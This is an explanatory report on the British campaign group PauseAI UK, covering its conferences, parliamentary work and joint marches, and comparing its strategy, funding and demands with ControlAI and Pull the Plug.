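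The government's response was mild. Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" and were ready to work with international partners. According to Foot, Haigh spoke on the same day as the protest, so she and the protesters were probably reacting to the same news.

### Conferences, tools and joint campaigns

PauseAI UK and PauseAI Global share work as well as a strategy, most visibly in PauseCon, a series of training conferences that the British team ran for Global. At the first, in London, between 50 and 60 volunteers learned organising and public speaking, handed out leaflets and held a protest. One of the volunteers, Didier Coeurnelle, later initiated and funded the next conference, in Brussels.

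PauseCon Brussels drew about 80 people from fifteen countries. Within weeks, participants had founded PauseAI Belgium and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for neglecting AI risk. Eight MEPs attended the last day, a public conference in the European Parliament. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through parliament, suggested there that the Act's code of practice could go further. Miller recalls him suggesting that the code cover AI that companies use internally, whereas da Rui and Fournes describe conditional limits on development past certain capability thresholds.

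Both organisations list the conference among their achievements, so a comparison of their records could count it twice. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters planned and delivered most of the visible work of early 2026, while Global staffed, funded and connected them. The organisations' leaders also appear at each other's events. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the crowd at the February march in London that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down".

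PauseAI UK built Catalyse, an online platform where volunteers can find projects that suit their skills, location and free time. They can claim tasks, report progress, start projects and recruit others. In mid-2026, Global was considering using it across the whole federation.

Global introduced Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Each chapter chooses its own targets. Activoice gave PauseAI its first actual figures for participation in a campaign. But politicians may take a one-minute email less seriously than a letter that took an evening to write, and da Rui and Fournes want to demonstrate commitment, among other things.

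Global has coordinated two campaigns across the federation. The first, around an AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. The second, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophic risk. The French chapter ran a survey that *Le Monde* covered, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and recruited six partner organisations.

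It is unclear what PauseAI UK did in these two campaigns, or whether it was one of the twelve chapters that took part in the first. Da Rui and Fournes report no British results from either campaign, and Miller's review of the chapter's year doesn't mention them. The joint campaigns were probably a small part of the chapter's work.

### Campaigns led from Britain

PauseAI UK's best-known campaign was an open letter in August 2025 to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. PauseAI UK's members emailed their MPs to ask for support, and 63 politicians eventually signed.

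An article in *TIME* about the letter established that Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to the model before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller points to this sequence but doesn't claim outright that the letter caused the change. The letter may have helped, but Google could have already planned the access, or could have been responding to the institute or the press. PauseAI UK has a stronger claim to credit for the signatures and for prompting the article.

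Some of the signatories spoke that December in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on laws. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped organise it and sent a memo to every MP. Miller believes Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam used its notes in their speeches. An earlier screening in Parliament of a documentary about a failed Californian AI bill reached fewer people. Miller recalled that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended, besides PauseAI's own volunteers.

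The debate led PauseAI UK to submit evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and propose that the AI Security Institute receive reports of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. By June 2026 Mohamed had tabled one of PauseAI UK's amendments and asked the group for help with questions to ministers. Lake had not tabled the amendment but stayed in touch. Tabling only puts an amendment forward, and it is unclear whether Parliament adopted this one.

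These results only partly fit the shared theory. Members' emails helped with the Hassabis letter, but the speeches and the amendment came from advising a few sympathetic politicians, work that Da Rui and Fournes mostly assign to policy organisations. A small chapter can brief three MPs long before it can recruit 20 determined voters in every MP's constituency, and those contacts may be useful if its membership grows later.

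PauseAI UK also launched a campaign in mid-2026 for an AI Liability Bill, which would make developers more responsible for harm their systems cause. Miller thinks the bill is the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass soon, and hopes such campaigns will also increase PauseAI's influence. In October, according to CiudadCCS, the House of Commons Library reported that Britain still had no specific AI legislation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI law and an independent regulator.

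## How does PauseAI UK differ from ControlAI and other UK groups?

ControlAI is the British campaign group whose aims come closest to PauseAI UK's. It wants governments to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because its leaders believe such a system could cause human extinction. PauseAI UK shares that fear but mostly organises volunteers, while ControlAI concentrates on meeting politicians.

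### ControlAI's money, staff and demand

ControlAI began in October 2023. Its *Privacy Policy* gives its registered name in Britain as Secure Future Research Ltd. ControlAI also has an American non-profit, which the British company seems to have funded at first. ControlAI's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) has a Washington address and lists donations of €110,001 to €120,000 for February to December 2025, all or nearly all from Secure Future Research.

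Those donations went to only one part of ControlAI, whose total budget is unclear. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, puts ControlAI's staff in 2025 at fewer than 15. They estimate, mostly from gut feeling, that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of winning an international ban. About three of the staff lobbied in Britain, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. lgonza acknowledges a conflict of interest as a member of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI.

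| | PauseAI UK | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form in Britain | Company limited by guarantee, not a charity | Non-profit company, not a charity |
| Leader | Joseph Miller, director | Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive |
| Staff | A director, a deputy director and perhaps others | Fewer than 15 across all countries in 2025 |
| Money | About £100,000 a year | Total unclear |
| Demand | A treaty to pause more powerful general AI until it is safe | An international ban on superintelligence |
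| Main method | Organising volunteers and protests | Briefing politicians |
| Volunteers | About 100 who reliably turn up | About 2,000 worldwide who have offered five minutes a week |

ControlAI has no system for taking small donations and asks individuals to get in touch only if they are considering giving $100,000 or more. One gift of that size would fund PauseAI UK for about nine months.

The two demands are closer than they look. PauseAI would stop companies from training any general system above a set threshold, which would include the ordinary successors of today's chatbots. ControlAI's ban applies to superintelligence, so in principle a company could keep improving its models for some time. But Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would at least significantly slow progress in general-purpose AI.

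### What the politicians signed

ControlAI measures its progress in Britain mainly by how many politicians publicly support its campaign. Its *Campaign Statement* lists about 120, from Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza put the total at 125 in May 2026, including 93 at Westminster.

These politicians did not sign up to a ban. They agreed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Some may want more AI development in Britain, not less. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who helps lead the campaign, said that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

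ControlAI's supporters went further in September 2026. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

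ControlAI very probably organised the letter, although Stan says only that ControlAI published it. ControlAI had drafted Sobel's bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and four of the five signatories Stan names (Butler, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster) are on ControlAI's list of supporters.

The bill would make it a crime to develop AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. The government rejected the bill as the wrong approach. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without government support.

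Burnham moved somewhat closer to the campaigners on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a "core principle". A government could accept this principle without supporting a ban or a pause. It is unclear whether ControlAI, PauseAI UK or the alarming news of the autumn contributed most to Burnham's shift.

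### Moyer's four roles

PauseAI Global regards ControlAI as a partner with a different job. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, who argued in 2001 that a lasting movement needs people in four roles:

- Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal.
- Change agents organise those citizens and gradually win over the majority.
- Reformers work within institutions, where they brief politicians and draft policy.
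- Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.

Da Rui and Fournes classify ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and PauseAI as a change agent. They see PauseAI's marches as a way to show politicians how many voters care, though they expect readers to mistake the group for a rebel because it protests.

PauseAI UK's work overlaps with ControlAI's. PauseAI UK proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and ControlAI was working on the same bill. In March 2026 Sobel tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The groups also share at least one ally in Ben Lake, one of the MPs closest to PauseAI UK, who is on ControlAI's list.

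PauseAI UK's amendment was by far the milder of the two, because it only concerned reporting cyberattacks to the AI Security Institute. Its planned liability bill is far less drastic than a ban. PauseAI UK has therefore asked Parliament for less than ControlAI has, even though it holds street marches while ControlAI briefs politicians in private.

ControlAI also does some of the change agent's work. It has 180,000 email subscribers, and 30,000 supporters have contacted their politicians through its website, most of them in the United States. In Britain, it invites people to join local "Citizens Chapters". But Miotti and colleagues admit that they lack the staff to organise their supporters properly. ControlAI's five minutes a week is about a fourteenth of the five hours a month that Miller expects from a dedicated volunteer. With $50 million a year, ControlAI would coach local leaders, fund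 events and help new groups start, which would bring it much closer to what PauseAI does now.

### Why politicians don't act

The two organisations disagree about what holds politicians back. Miotti and colleagues think most politicians have never heard anyone explain the danger plainly, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win their support. Da Rui and Fournes blame the lack of pressure from voters, and they describe an imaginary failed briefing in which the expert works for ControlAI.

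ControlAI's results partly support its view. According to lgonza, nearly half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign later signed the statement. Emails from the public brought in only about 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters, so politicians evidently didn't need pressure from large numbers of angry voters before they would sign.

A politician risks little by signing a fairly mild statement, though, and most of ControlAI's supporters have no power over government policy. lgonza found records of about one meeting between ControlAI and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI in the same period. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but the government refused to support ControlAI's bill. Da Rui and Fournes would expect this when voters apply too little pressure, although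 ministers might have rejected the bill anyway because they thought it unworkable or bad for the economy.

### Pull the Plug and the February march

Pull the Plug campaigns mainly about harm that AI is already doing. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints including misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to train models and the environmental impact of data centres, but not human extinction. The group wants regulation and democratic oversight to replace what it calls "Big Tech's undemocratic control". It doesn't call for an end to AI, despite its name.

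On 28 February 2026 it marched with PauseAI UK. PauseAI reported that the march started at OpenAI's London office, went through King's Cross and passed Google's and Meta's buildings. Their partners included Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies, where members of the public meet to decide on policy. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), an account by one of its media volunteers, also names Mad Youth Organise as a partner.

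The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. PauseAI pointed out that Demis Hassabis had already done so in principle. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition also asked the government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. These demands could conflict, because an assembly with binding powers might vote against a pause.

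The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that "thousands" took part, while PauseAI put the number at 300 and Pull the Plug at 500. The organisers' figures are much more believable, because both groups had an incentive to report a large crowd and neither claimed more than 500.

### Do coalitions dilute the message?

Before the February march, Miller said it would be the first coalition protest by AI activist groups, as far as he knew, and he expected it to be the largest protest about AI to date. He had noticed that most people in AI safety like broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. To keep PauseAI UK's message clear, he gave the group its own sign-up page and demands, which focused on slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

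A coalition can bring out people who would never attend a protest about extinction, and some of them may become interested in that issue once they are there. This is a considerable advantage for a group that wants politicians to see large numbers of worried voters.

The Extinction Rebellion account shows the drawback. When a passer-by asked the volunteer about her biggest fears, she thought first of warfare and surveillance. She found those hard to explain to a stranger, so she began with the energy and water that data centres use. She wrote that the marchers were "asking for a pause", by which she meant time for the public to decide what AI is for. She didn't mention extinction. The passer-by heard about a pause without hearing PauseAI's main reason for wanting one, and a separate sign-up page couldn't fix that. But PauseAI UK can't put all the blame on its partners, given the complaint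 that its own speaker didn't mention extinction either.

ControlAI would probably see this as a reason to avoid such alliances. Its opinion of PauseAI, and of street protest, is unclear, but it counts time its staff spend campaigning about job losses or AI ethics as a failure. Miotti and colleagues argue that a vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws that don't prevent superintelligence. They blame some of the environmental movement's failures on its willingness to accept anyone who feels positively about the environment. Even so, they say that with $500 million a year they would gladly fund groups with other approaches, provided those groups were honest, open and democratic.

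PauseAI Global's position is less clear. Da Rui and Fournes list the February march among PauseAI's achievements, but they also promise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They regard groups that build on such sentiment as Moyer's rebels, and worry about the hostile and sometimes violent tone of anti-AI campaigning. It is unclear whether they would count Pull the Plug among these groups. They also want alliances that people across the political spectrum can accept. Pull the Plug's sign-up form for its December march offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ and trade union blocs, which might put off some conservative voters.

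Keeping away from other groups would not fully protect PauseAI's message either, because journalists can easily treat campaigners with different concerns about AI as one movement, even if they march separately. Huck magazine's October 2026 feature *The people fighting back against an AI future* begins with Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her studies on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. It then turns to redundancies, artists' unpaid work and data centres' electricity use.

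### Separate marches in the autumn

On 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's own rally, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills reports that they demanded state controls on the growth of AI and data centres. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", a slogan that would also have suited PauseAI's rally.

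It is unclear whether PauseAI UK supported the December march. Mills names only Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as organisers, and Pull the Plug's sign-up page mentions no partners. PauseAI UK could still have encouraged its members to go.

The separate dates can be explained without a quarrel. PauseAI UK had grown since February and had less need of partners to draw a crowd, and holding its own rally avoided mixed demands. Supporters of both causes could also attend both events. Miller had found Pull the Plug's organisers "very sincere and good to work with" before the February march, and neither group appears to have criticised the other publicly since.
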